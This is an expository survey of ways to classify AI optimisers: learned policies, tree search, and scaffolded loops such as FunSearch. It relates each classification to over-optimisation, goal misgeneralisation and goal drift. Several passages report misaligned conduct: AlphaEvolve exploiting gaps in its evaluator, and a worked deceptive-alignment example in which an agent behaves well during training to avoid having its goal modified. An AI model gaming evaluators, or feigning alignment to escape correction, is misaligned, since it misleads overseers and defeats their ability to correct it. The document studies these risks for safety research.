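# Ways of classifying strong optimisers as trained policies, explicit search or scaffolded systems

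## What is being classified, and what a good classification should predict

In artificial intelligence, an optimiser is a system whose outputs score unusually high on some objective. The objective is the quantity used to rank outcomes, such as the chance of winning a chess game or the profit on a share portfolio. Programmers may write it into the code, or an observer may have to infer it from what the system does.

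Optimisers reach high scores by different means. Some learn from millions of examples to answer straight away, and others try many options and keep the best. Some recent ones put a language model (a network trained to continue text) inside a larger program that tests its proposals. Safety researchers disagree about which of these differences matter. If one sort of optimiser is more likely than another to exploit a flawed measure, or to carry the wrong goal into a new setting, developers need to know which sort they are building.

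### A chess network, a tree search and a program-writing loop

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, labelled the positions from 10 million human chess games with Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that searches through future moves. They trained neural networks to reproduce the labels. One version learned only to copy Stockfish's preferred move. Given a position, it computes a probability for each of 1,968 possible moves and plays the move with the highest. A mapping from situations to actions is a policy, and this one is a trained policy because the network learned it in training.

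Another version learned a value function, which estimates how well a position, or a move in that position, will turn out. If Q(s, a) is the estimated chance of winning after move a in position s, choosing the move with the largest Q also gives a policy. This was the strong version, and its largest network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess. But the network has to run once for every legal move, about 30 times in an average position, so it does not choose a move in one pass. A better example of one-pass play is the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program. In the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues held between engines, that network reached 2292 without search, compared with 2299 for their own best network.

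A program can also choose moves from nothing but the rules of the game. The usual method is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree with the current position at the root and a branch for each move. It repeats four steps:

1. Selection: starting at the root, follow the most promising branch at each fork until the tree runs out.
2. Expansion: add the positions that the legal moves lead to.
3. Simulation: estimate the new position's worth, in the simplest case by playing random moves to the end of the game and noting who won.
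4. Backpropagation: carry the result back up the path, updating the count of visits and wins at every position on it.

"Promising" has an exact meaning in the selection step. A common rule, UCB1, gives each move the score w/n + C√(ln N / n), where n is the number of visits to the move, w the wins among them, N the visits to the position above and C a constant. Suppose one move has 60 wins from 100 visits, another has 5 from 10, and C is 1.4. The scores are about 0.90 and 1.46, so the search tries the second move next, because it has been visited much less. The search therefore explores some moves more than others, and *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (2022) describes the result as an asymmetric tree, deeper where early estimates look good. For the board game Go, which has around 10^170 legal positions, *Multi-primitive in-memory computing for Monte Carlo tree search* (2026)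 gives 5,000 rounds per move as typical, after which the program plays the move with the most visits. This is explicit search because the program generates several candidates, scores each and chooses by score, in steps that an observer can identify.

FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, searches over programs instead of moves. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied it to the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in an n-dimensional grid, with three values per dimension, such that no three points lie in a line. The language model writes a short function that assigns each point a priority, and a fixed program adds points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. An "evaluate" function then scores the result. FunSearch discards programs that overrun their limits or give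 invalid output, and stores the rest in a database. For the next round it draws two stored programs, favouring high scorers and short ones, pastes them into a prompt in order of score, and has the model write the next version. The database is divided into separate populations, and FunSearch periodically wipes the worse half of them and restarts each from a copy of a good program. The system found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before, using about a million samples per experiment and without changing the model's weights.

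The evaluator is the part that scores candidates. The outer loop is the part outside the model that controls what the model is shown and which outputs are kept. A scaffolded system is the model together with its outer loop, tools, memory and scoring. For many tasks, such as summarisation, nobody can write an exact evaluator, so developers train a reward model, a network that scores answers and predicts which of two a person would prefer. The simplest outer loop is best-of-n, which samples n answers, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score.

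These systems also do their computation at different times. Labelling the chess network's training data took the equivalent of 8,864 days of unparallelised Stockfish computation, all before the network played a game. This work belongs to training time, when the weights are still changing, and doing it in advance is called amortised optimisation. Run time begins when the finished system is given a problem. Tree search with random play-outs does all its computation then. FunSearch starts from an already trained model and draws its million samples at run time, for the problem at hand.

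### Three safety properties, and how to measure them

An objective that a machine can compute is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Over-optimisation, or a Goodhart effect, means raising the proxy until what it stands for stops improving or gets worse. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports exploits of this kind by AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor. Some problems required a quantity to be positive everywhere, and when the evaluator checked only a finite set of points, AlphaEvolve would exploit the gaps between them.

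Measuring over-optimisation requires a second score that the system is not optimising. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its verdicts. As they optimised harder against the proxies, the gold score rose and then fell. The fall indicates over-optimisation. A gap between the two scores is not enough, because noise in a proxy will also make it overstate the true score, and Gao and colleagues show that under simple assumptions about the noise, the true score keeps rising along with the proxy. Programming contests already provide a second score, since they test entries on public cases first and on private ones later.

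Generalisation is performance in situations unlike those in training, and measuring it requires separate tests of skill and goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game, CoinRun, in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles and ran to the end but generally ignored the coin, which showed that its skill had generalised without the intended goal. They counted runs in which the agent died or got stuck separately from runs in which it missed the coin but reached the end. They also worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would hit it by accident, so that they wouldn't mistake luck for a correct goal.

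*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that fits any learning system. A model has the skill for a task in some setting if it can learn to do the task well there with only a little tuning, compared with learning from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does that task well there without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the model has the skill for the intended task in a new setting, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal instead. Shah and colleagues admit that their account of skill is provisional. One of their agents learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure of skill. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong order, it followed that partner expertly and accumulated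 penalties, which was goal misgeneralisation.

Goal stability is how far a system keeps pursuing the same goal over time, across contexts and under pressure. It differs from goal generalisation, since an agent can pursue the wrong goal very steadily, as the CoinRun agent did. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a simulated fund to manage and a goal such as cutting the portfolio's emissions, then sent them news and emails that favoured profit. The drift score compares each run with an unpressured baseline. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into stocks that suit the goal in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A second score covers inaction, such as failing to sell stocks left over from an earlier, temporary goal. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal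 Drift*, scored each step separately instead of using a running total, so that the scores would show when an agent strayed and then recovered. A step scores 0 when all the money fits the goal and 1 when none does.

This is the least settled of the three measurements. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that current testing has no general criterion for goal drift. It describes distinguishing drift from acceptable adaptation, such as new priorities after new intelligence, as an open problem. A single number may also combine different faults. According to *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), an agent can stray because the goal has dropped out of its later contexts, or because the goal is still there but the model has lost the link between it and the object it concerns. These faults need different repairs. More stability is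 also not always better, because an agent that resists drift may also resist correction, as Menon and colleagues point out.

### When a distinction predicts something

There are many ways to classify optimisers, so this report judges each distinction by what it predicts. A distinction predicts a property if systems that fall on different sides of it, but are otherwise alike, differ in that property. A distinction can predict over-optimisation but not goal stability, and one that predicts none of the three properties may still be useful for other purposes, such as explaining speed.

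Playing strength illustrates the form of the comparison, although it is not a safety property. In the tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, the policy network of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, reached an Elo rating of 1777 on its own, and its value network reached 1992. With 400 rounds of tree search, AlphaZero reached 2470. Comparing the team's transformer (2299) with Stockfish (2711) is much less informative, because they differ in training and in the information they receive as well as in search. Ruoss and colleagues note that such comparisons carry many caveats.

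Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, ran a comparison more relevant to safety. Their agents had to keep working until an external checker confirmed a requested number of valid items. In some settings, agents with a standard outer loop finished no tasks, and neither did agents whose loop only tested for completion. A loop that tracked the remaining work raised the success rate to 25–50%. So whether the loop tracks remaining work predicts whether an agent persists with a countable goal. Testing whether it also predicts resistance to a rival goal would take another experiment.

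Mixed systems make clean comparisons hard. Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero both combine search with learned evaluation. Ruoss and colleagues count the value-based chess network as searchless, yet it scores some 30 candidate moves and picks the best, which on a literal reading is explicit search one move deep. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found largely parallel pathways for different candidate moves inside a Leela network, so even a single pass may contain some form of search. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained one model to supply the legal moves, the next position and the values, and ran tree search around it. They also trained a model to write out the search as text. An ordinary chess program fits both categories in Abram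 Demski's essay *Selection vs Control*. It is control because the program steers through one game whose moves it cannot take back, and selection because it tries many moves within each turn before committing to one.

A change that reclassifies a system under one view usually reclassifies it under others. Adding tree search to a policy network changes the algorithm, shifts more of the work to run time, gives the network an outer loop, and makes the play look different from outside. If over-optimisation then gets worse, the result fits all four views. It is also unclear what "alike in other respects" should hold fixed. One candidate is the KL divergence, a measure of how far optimisation has moved a model from its starting behaviour. But Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning (training on a reward signal) produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n does, and they advise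 against using it to compare methods.

Careful design removes part of the difficulty. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of FunSearch-like systems in enough detail to replay a chosen moment with only the model or only the prompt changed. Comparisons between whole systems are harder to interpret. On one contest problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 although its public score had gone up. The two systems differ in how they select programs, what they put in the prompt and how they maintain variety, so the comparison alone cannot show which of these was responsible.

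The four views begin from the same broad notion of an optimiser and add different conditions to it. For example, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser by its internal structure and reserves the word mesa-optimiser for a learned model that itself searches. Shah and colleagues attribute goals to a model without requiring that it represent them internally.

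| View | What it inspects | What an observer needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Internal search | The algorithm, including computation inside a network's weights | Whether the system itself compares candidates against an objective |
| Timing | When the optimisation takes place | How much of the work comes before the problem arises, and how much after |
| Whole loop | The model together with its outer loop, evaluator, memory and tools | What proposes candidates, what scores them and which ones survive |
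| Behaviour | Outputs across many situations | Which outcomes the system reliably brings about, by whatever mechanism |

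## The view that internal search is what matters

Hubinger and colleagues classify systems as optimisers by their algorithms, not their results. Under their definition, an optimiser searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective that it explicitly represents. They therefore count a good chess program as an optimiser but not a bottle cap, even though the cap very reliably keeps water in a bottle.

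The optimiser behind a bottle cap is the human designer, who compared ways of closing a bottle and chose this one. The cap itself runs no algorithm. Image classifiers generally aren't optimisers either, because although training has reduced the network's error rate, the network does not search when it labels a picture. Learning algorithms do qualify, since they search through possible settings of a network's weights, and so do planning algorithms.

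An observer therefore can't identify this kind of optimiser from behaviour alone. Two programs might play identical chess, one by searching and the other by looking up moves in an enormous table, but only the one that searches would qualify. Hubinger and colleagues use a separate term, the behavioural objective, for the goal that an observer would infer from a system's actions. Every object has a behavioural objective, but it may be uninformative. For example, a bottle cap perfectly maximises a score that equals 1 if it behaves as it actually does and 0 otherwise. They expect a searching system to have a more informative behavioural objective because it picks its outputs by a consistent standard. They acknowledge in a footnote that this is an assumption, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent goal.

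### How training might produce a searching network

Training is itself a search, usually by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights in small steps that reduce error. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimiser and its criterion the base objective. If the trained network also searches, they call it a mesa-optimiser (from the Greek for "below"), and the standard by which it ranks its options is the mesa-objective. The term "mesa-optimiser" refers to the whole network, not a smaller agent inside it. Programmers write only the base objective, and the mesa-objective is whatever standard happened to produce good results in training.

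Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this view with an analogy to evolution, which selects organisms for genetic fitness. Plants carry out responses that evolution has tuned, while humans plan for things like food and company rather than genetic fitness, so some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues don't expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny.

Their main argument for expecting learned search concerns variety. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit means halving the set of remaining candidates. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy, and training can spend P bits in all. Producing a network that can do x bits of search at run time costs f(x) of them. The remaining bits go into ready-made responses, and training has to spread those over all N situations. The optimisation that reaches each situation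 is then

(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that training finds the x that makes this largest. Take a budget of 1,000 bits, and let each bit of run-time search cost 20 bits of training. With 10 kinds of situation, a network with no search gets 100 bits per situation, while one that puts the whole budget into search gets 50. With 100 kinds, the network without search gets only 10 and the searching one still gets 50. In general, one more bit of search pays for itself when it costs fewer than N bits of training.

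Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its weakest assumption is that the situations have nothing in common. Real chess positions have a lot in common, so a response tuned on one helps with others. In 2019 they thought a network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like tree search. Networks have since played at master level without an external search algorithm. Either ready-made responses work better than the toy model predicts because positions share structure, or the networks have learned to do some of the search internally.

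Other conditions push in different directions:

- Pressure towards short programs favours search. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more space than a general method for solving mazes, so even training on one maze could produce a general solver.
- Pressure towards fast answers works against search, which takes time at run time. But if search arises anyway, the same pressure favours a mesa-objective that is cheap to compute, and this may be a crude proxy for the base objective.
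- Memory that lasts from one step to the next makes search easier to run, and larger networks can represent more algorithms, including searching ones.
- Tasks that involve predicting people may favour search, since a network that can model human planning might reuse the same machinery to plan.
- Search that programmers build in by hand, such as Monte Carlo tree search, leaves less for the network to gain by learning its own.

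Gradient descent also has to be able to find a search algorithm. Half of one may not improve the score at all, and training by small improvements can only reach a complete one if most of the steps on the way already raise the score.

### Why safety properties may not carry over

Hubinger and colleagues argue that even if a base objective would be safe to maximise, this tells developers little about a mesa-optimiser trained on it. In their notation, training chooses the weights θ that maximise the expected value of O_base(π_θ), where π_θ is the network's policy. That policy is in turn the one that maximises the mesa-objective, O_mesa. The mesa-objective affects the training score only through the network's behaviour on the training data, so any mesa-objective that produces the same behaviour there scores equally well.

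Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze where every door is red. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" produce the same behaviour there. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, an agent with the second objective will navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door. They call an agent like this pseudo-aligned, since its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not elsewhere.

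Better data may not solve the problem. In another example, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay between press and reward shows that the press itself doesn't earn the reward, so the data distinguish maximising button presses from maximising lamplight. But an agent with either objective would press the button as often as it can, so training, which selects on output, doesn't separate the two agents.

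The worst case described in "Risks from Learned Optimization" is deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimiser pursues the base objective during training only to protect a different objective of its own. For this to happen, the mesa-optimiser must have an objective that extends beyond the next weight update, know something about the base objective and the selection taking place, and expect the threat of modification to end. The paper's example is an agent on a small grid that runs for five rounds, the first two of them training. Training rewards reaching corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B in the first round, training changes its objective and it goes to A from then on, so it visits B only once. If it goes to A in both training rounds, it keeps its objective and can visit B three times. An agent that knows all this and compares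 the two plans will choose the second.

The argument for a failure of transfer is much stronger than that for deception. It requires only that several objectives fit the training data, which is common in machine learning. Deception also requires the system to have a long-range objective and to know a good deal about training. Hubinger and colleagues described their work as speculative.

### Selection and control

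Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* in June 2019 as a response to this definition, which he thought covered only half of what people mean by optimisation. A selection process can try any candidate in its search space, get feedback and then try another, and only the final choice counts. His standard example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly modifies a candidate solution and tests the result. A control process has only one path. For example, a heat-seeking missile reads its sensors and adjusts its fins, and every adjustment changes where it can go next. *Control vs Selection* (2024) contrasts this with finding the same target using a device that teleports its user to any point in space and back, as often as needed.

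The difference affects measurement. An observer can measure how strongly a selection process optimises by comparing its output with a random draw from the search space. A missile doesn't search through a set of alternatives, so the observer has to decide what other flights were possible, what an unguided one would look like, and perhaps what the missile's objective is, since it may not be explicitly represented anywhere.

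Demski arranges examples in order of how much they resemble agents:

| System | How it reaches its outcome | Does it compare candidates? |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | A fixed shape, with no meaningful sensors or moving parts | No |
| Thermostat | Senses the temperature and corrects departures from a target | No |
| Plant | Many sensors and responses, with no apparent target represented anywhere | No |
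| Guided missile | Tracks its target with a simple model of the world and steers by formula | Probably not |
| Chess program | Examines many moves before playing each one | Yes |

Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimiser requires internal search, so it includes a chess program that searches but not a missile that uses a formula instead. Demski objects that systems start to look like agents before they meet this definition. Such a missile may have a model of the world and work out how to reach an objective within that model, yet under the definition it has no goal. Demski adds that he isn't sure how real missiles work.

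The chess program is also a control process, and Demski says that putting a search inside a control process is the best known way to make it powerful. A search can also contain a control problem. When each test of a candidate uses a lot of resources, choosing what to test next becomes a control problem, because resources spent on a bad test can't be recovered. Some algorithms build a model of which candidates tend to score well, and could search that model to plan the next test.

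### Where the boundary lies

Demski tries three criteria for separating selection from control and finds counterexamples to each.

Perfect feedback doesn't separate selection from control in Demski's classification. Demski counts gradient descent and chess programs as selection, although gradient descent usually estimates the error from a sample of the data and a chess program can't know the true value of a move. A thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a control process. The criterion looks promising because it explains the extremes. If testing candidates takes no resources, a system can test all of them, and if testing is impossible, it has to commit to one untested.

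Selection could also be defined as a process in which earlier choices don't change the value of later ones. The multi-armed bandit problem is a counterexample. A gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. Pulling one lever doesn't affect the other machines, so the gambler counts as a selector under this definition. But Demski considers this control, because the gambler keeps every loss and has to weigh trying unfamiliar machines against playing the best one so far. Tree search chooses which moves to explore using UCB1, a formula designed for bandit problems. A gambler who uses the formula can lose real money, whereas a loss in a tree of simulated games only uses up computing time, so knowing a system's formula isn't enough to tell whether it is doing selection or control.

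Demski's preferred criterion distinguishes offline from online algorithms. Only the end result matters for an offline algorithm, so gradient descent can run for millions of steps before it produces anything useful. If a website instead trained its network while serving customers, the algorithm would be online and every outcome would matter. Natural selection is a counterexample because it is plainly a selection process but looks more like an online algorithm than an offline one.

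Demski ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing an object instead of two kinds of object. We treat a trained network as a control process with one chance when we ask how its answers will turn out in the real world. We treat a missile as a selection process when we look inside it for beliefs, goals and plans. Some objects suit one analysis better, and a game-playing program needs both. Demski says he is still somewhat confused about this.

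If the suggestion is right, the label depends on where the observer draws the boundary and which outcomes count. Best-of-n is selection when only the chosen answer to a prompt matters, but in a long conversation, each answer the user has read is a step the system can't take back. One reader who replied to the essay doubts that internal structure is much help in predicting behaviour, since a robot built on one strategy can imitate a robot built on another. This reader thinks the distinction widens the range of systems one should expect but doesn't narrow down what any of them will do.

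### Searching a map or the territory

John Wentworth's *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) instead distinguishes searches by where the candidates are, in the world or in a model of it. A route planner compares routes on a map, while a thermostat acts on the room itself. The algorithm can be the same for both kinds of search. For example, someone who wants the heaviest rock that doesn't exceed a reference weight can compare the rocks in a pile on a balance, or weigh them all first and run the same comparisons in a spreadsheet.

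A map takes work to make, but its maker can start before knowing the task and reuse it afterwards. With 1,000 rocks and only a balance, searching the pile takes up to 2,000 comparisons for each reference weight. Sorting the rocks takes about 10,000, as readers of the essay pointed out, but each new weight then needs only about 10, so by the sixth task sorting has taken fewer comparisons in total. Searching the territory makes fewer assumptions. A map may mislead because the scale drifted or someone mistyped a weight, and the rock chosen from the spreadsheet may be hard to find in the pile.

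Wentworth thinks that this is usually the distinction people want when they talk about selection and control, because alternatives that never happened exist only in a model. The two distinctions differ on evolution, which Demski counts as selection even though it tests real organisms and has no map. Readers objected that maps are physical things too, and that the difference between searching a map and searching the world may be one of degree. For example, a missile might follow GPS to the target area and then use its own sensors, and a person looking for a shop alternates between checking the phone and the street.

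The distinction also helps with a dispute over Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (February 2026). Ngo proposes describing an intelligent agent's goals as goal-models, which represent how the agent wants the world to be, rather than as utility functions, which assign a number to every possible world. An architect may have a detailed idea of a cathedral and see what would bring the building closer to it, without being able to score every other cathedral. Ngo likens this to a rocket that keeps correcting its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be.

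Ngo thinks control works best near the goal. A chief executive can steer a company along a steady upward path, but a school student who hopes to become a chief executive is too far from that goal to steer towards it, and first has to select among plans. Similarly, a dancer controls a performance after choosing the piece. These examples suggest that selection is the outer layer and control the inner one, but Ngo proposes a further layer of control outside both. People choose goals and plans that fit their picture of themselves, and keep adjusting their lives to maintain that picture.

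A comment on the essay disputes the examples of the student and the dancer. The student will have only one career, so can't try several and keep the best. A dancer who learned six dances, performed them all for a coach and kept the coach's favourite would be closer to selection, because the only remaining gap is between the coach's taste and the competition judge's. According to the commenter, what matters is how large a gap the agent has to cross using its model of the world. Ngo and the commenter are describing different parts of the same case. The student compares many careers using a model of the world, then pursues one in reality. The example gives no reason to call the student exclusively a selector or a controller, but it does show that errors would enter through the student's predictions about careers nobody has tried.

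### What the view predicts

If internal search is what matters, a system that has it should over-optimise a flawed objective more than one that doesn't. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a learned algorithm that isn't an optimiser might never pursue its objective far enough to stop producing good outcomes, in which case developers could safely train on a less accurate objective. Demski's essay supplies a mechanism. A search inside a control process finds options that score well in the system's model, but their actual results depend on the world, so a stronger search has more opportunity to find options that the model overrates. The prediction covers only the optimisation pressure that search adds at run time. Training is also a search, and it can exploit a flawed measure even if the finished network never compares options.

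This view predicts that a system that searches will stay capable in new situations, because it can work out an answer there instead of relying on one prepared in training. It should also keep its mesa-objective, so a pseudo-aligned searcher should competently pursue the wrong goal, like the agent that navigates to red objects. *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* (May 2026) makes a similar prediction about a related distinction. Systems that act on predictions about how to reach an outcome, such as a tree search playing Connect Four, should generalise towards their goal, while behaviour shaped by past selection should generalise rather poorly. The CoinRun agent is a difficult case for a strict version of the internal-search view, because the behavioural tests that exposed its wrong goal did not depend on finding a search inside it.

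The predicted stability of a mesa-optimiser's objective depends on the stage of training. While the mesa-optimiser openly pursues its own objective, poor scores lead training to change that objective. Once it becomes fully deceptive, its objective hardly affects its outputs, so training does little to alter it. Hubinger and colleagues say that the objective may then "crystallize", apart from random drift and any pressure towards simpler or faster computation. The objective would be very stable, but the behaviour would change abruptly once the system no longer expected to be modified. A test that measures only drift in behaviour would miss this until the behaviour changed.

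In 2019, Demski warned that a system without internal search may still optimise powerfully for the wrong thing. He thought this could produce severe misalignment, though not through an explicitly planned treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates until betrayal would serve its goals better. He also cautioned that nobody understood mesa-optimisers well enough to be confident about such claims.

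By 2021, in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski had moved further from the search-based definition. He argues that if a searching system and a non-searching one are equally effective at reaching a bad outcome, they are equally concerning. He also doubts anyone can say where search stops. Brute-force search gradually becomes heuristic search, then methods such as Newton's, which improve a guess by exploiting the structure of the problem, then direct solution by calculus, and finally decision trees and lookup tables. His earlier reassurance about planned betrayal is weaker as a result, because a system that solves for its plan directly can still keep its knowledge of the goal separate from its knowledge of the world, which he considers critical to deception.

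Ngo objected that Demski's broader category of "mesa-controllers" includes any highly competent policy. Demski agreed and proposed excluding totally myopic systems, roughly those that don't steer anything beyond their present answer, but he couldn't settle on a definition of myopia either. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* also considers properties other than search, and argues that the ability to plan over long periods does most to raise the chance of a bad outcome.

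Demski's more promising suggestion is that, of the two parts of Hubinger and colleagues' definition, an explicitly represented objective may matter more than search. A system with such an objective can apply the same wrong goal everywhere. If a system without one learns a harmful habit, there is little reason to expect it to learn others that serve the same end. Testing this would require comparing networks that represent a goal explicitly but compute their actions directly with networks that search for actions using the same goal. If both kinds carry the wrong goal into new settings equally often, search does not predict the failure.

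## The view that the timing of optimisation is what matters

Demski doubted that anyone could say where search ends and lookup tables begin. But the work of filling in a table has to be done before anyone can use it. In 2022 Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, proposed classifying optimisers by when this work happens.

A direct optimiser works out a good answer to each problem as it arises, as Monte Carlo tree search does. An amortised optimiser applies a mapping from problems to answers that it has already learned. Millidge thought the two were likely to differ in their safety properties, and wanted people who make claims about future AI to say clearly which one they mean.

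### The two formulas

Let x be a problem, y a candidate answer, and f(y; x) the cost of giving that answer to that problem. In chess, x is a position, y is a move, and f could be the chance of losing after that move. A direct optimiser computes

y*(x) = argmin over y of f(y; x)

which is the answer with the lowest cost for this particular x. It has to repeat the computation for every new problem. An amortised optimiser instead has a mapping ŷ_θ, usually a neural network with weights θ, and training chooses

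θ* = argmin over θ of the average, across the training problems x, of L(ŷ_θ(x); x)

where L is a loss that measures how bad the network's answer is. At run time the system computes ŷ_θ*(x) and does no further minimising.

*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes two main choices of loss. A regression loss, ‖y*(x) − ŷ_θ(x)‖², measures the distance between the network's answer and a known solution. The chess network that copied Stockfish's moves learned in roughly this way, although its answers were probabilities. An objective-based loss uses the objective's value at the network's answer, f(ŷ_θ(x); x), so training needs a way to score answers but no solved examples. Many reinforcement learning methods for controlling robots work this way.

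The choice affects which faults a policy can develop. Regression copies the solutions in the data, good or bad, and treats two equally large errors as equally serious even if one is harmless and the other disastrous. It can also fail when a problem has several good answers. If half the examples steer left around a tree and half steer right, the average goes into the tree. An objective-based policy can settle on one side, but training will also push it towards any answer that f scores too favourably.

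These formulas follow Amos because Millidge's contained mistakes. His first version took a maximum instead of a minimum, which he corrected after a reader noticed. Another reader complained that the notation confused a network's parameters with its outputs, and proposed an argmin over outputs much like the first formula above.

To amortise a cost is to spread it out, and the term came into machine learning from statistics. In variational inference, a statistician approximates a complicated probability distribution by adjusting a simpler one until it gives the best fit. Doing this separately for every data point is direct optimisation. In amortised inference, a network learns to output the settings of the simpler distribution when given a data point. Amos timed such a network on 1,024 images of handwritten digits. It was about 25,000 times faster than a standard optimiser that started from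 scratch and reached the same quality.

### When training pays for itself

Suppose search takes 1,000 network calls per decision, a trained policy takes one, and training the policy takes a billion in total. After N decisions, search has used 1,000N calls and the policy has used 1,000,000,000 + N. The totals are equal when N = 1,000,000,000/999, which is about 1,001,000 decisions. After that, the policy has used fewer calls.

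This assumes that one round of training lasts and that both methods give equally good answers. If changing conditions force full retraining every 100,000 decisions, the policy uses 10,001 calls per decision and never becomes more efficient than search. The shortfall in answer quality from using a learned mapping is called the amortisation gap, and Amos says that amortised methods typically can't match the accuracy of standard algorithms. Shu (2017), in *Amortized Optimization*, calls prediction a "sketchy proposal" when the loss varies erratically with the problem and the answer, but thinks it may work if there is a recoverable pattern linking problems to their solutions.

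In Amos's account, successful applications usually deal with a narrow range of similar problems that ordinary methods can already solve one at a time. Outside that range, learning the mapping often takes more computation than solving the original problems would have. If there is a quick test of an answer's quality, the system can flag its failures and pass them to a slower solver. This is a limited safeguard, because a test based on f catches only answers that score badly on f and misses any that score well because f is a poor proxy.

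### Methods in between

Amos calls a model fully amortised if it never consults the objective f once training is over, and semi-amortised if it does. A simple semi-amortised method has a network propose a starting answer y₀ and then improves it by gradient descent:

y_t = y_(t−1) − α∇f(y_(t−1); x)

Here ∇f is the slope of the cost at the current answer and α sets the size of each step. Training can adjust the network so that the answer after the last step is good, even if the starting answer isn't. With no steps the method is fully amortised, and with thousands of steps the starting answer may hardly matter. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* (DragonGod, 2023) therefore treats direct and amortised optimisation as two ends of a spectrum.

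In *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020) compared two positions on this spectrum by training agents to control simulated robots. One policy mapped the robot's state straight to a choice of action. (They call this "direct amortization", but it isn't direct optimisation in Millidge's sense.) The other used the same network architecture but started from an initial guess and revised it five times at each time step, with the slope of the estimated value as an input. The iterative policy matched or outperformed the one-pass policy on every task.

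The iterative policy could also adapt to a new objective. Marino and colleagues trained it with one estimate of value, then gave it another, based on a learned model of the environment. It immediately performed as well as an agent trained with the new estimate. A one-pass policy can't do this because it receives feedback from the objective only during training.

But the iterative policy also overestimated value more. This fits the mechanism from Demski's essay, where a stronger search finds more of the options that a model overrates. The value estimates also serve as targets for training later ones, so the errors feed back into learning. Marino and colleagues had two networks estimate the value and used μ − βσ, where μ is the average of the two estimates and σ measures how much they disagree. Raising β from 1 to 2.5 penalised uncertain actions more heavily and reduced the overestimation.

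This is some evidence that optimising at run time makes a flawed measure more dangerous. The comparison is fairly clean because the architecture and the learning method were the same, but the extra optimisation also took place throughout training, so the experiment doesn't isolate timing. Amos describes the same fault in fully amortised policies that optimise the value estimate too hard early in training, and says that iterative policies make it worse.

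### The parallel with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers already made a similar distinction between model-free and model-based methods. Model-free methods use reward only to update a policy or a value function, and Millidge counts them as amortised. Model-based methods typically use a model of the environment to plan at each step, and he counts them as direct.

The match isn't exact, because Millidge includes Q-learning among the amortised methods even though an agent that takes the action with the highest learned value computes a small argmax at run time, as the value-based chess network did. A reader noticed that language models run at temperature zero, meaning without randomness, also take an argmax, since they output the most probable next token. In both cases the scores are learned estimates, and the system doesn't work out the consequences of each option when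 it chooses. Anyone who applies the distinction therefore has to specify how the system gets its scores as well as whether it takes a maximum.

Most planners are hybrids. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, a learned policy selects promising moves for the search to examine, and a learned value function evaluates the positions the search reaches. DragonGod adds that planning can also improve the policy by producing better training data. The break-even calculation may explain why hybrids are popular. If the same billion calls of training reduce the search from 1,000 calls per decision to 50, the calls saved exceed those used in training after about 1,053,000 decisions, only slightly later than for a policy with no search.

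Planning alone works best in narrow, well-defined settings such as board games. It struggles when there are many possible actions, when outcomes are partly random, or when the agent can't see everything relevant. Millidge told a reader that small errors in a model grow quickly over a long plan, so practical systems plan again after every step. He expected advanced AI to be a hybrid that relies mainly on amortised optimisation. He thought humans are hybrids too, since they act from habit in familiar situations and can plan when a task is new and they have the energy. The hybrid programs he knew of used their learned parts in fixed ways, whereas people can switch between habit and planning depending on the task.

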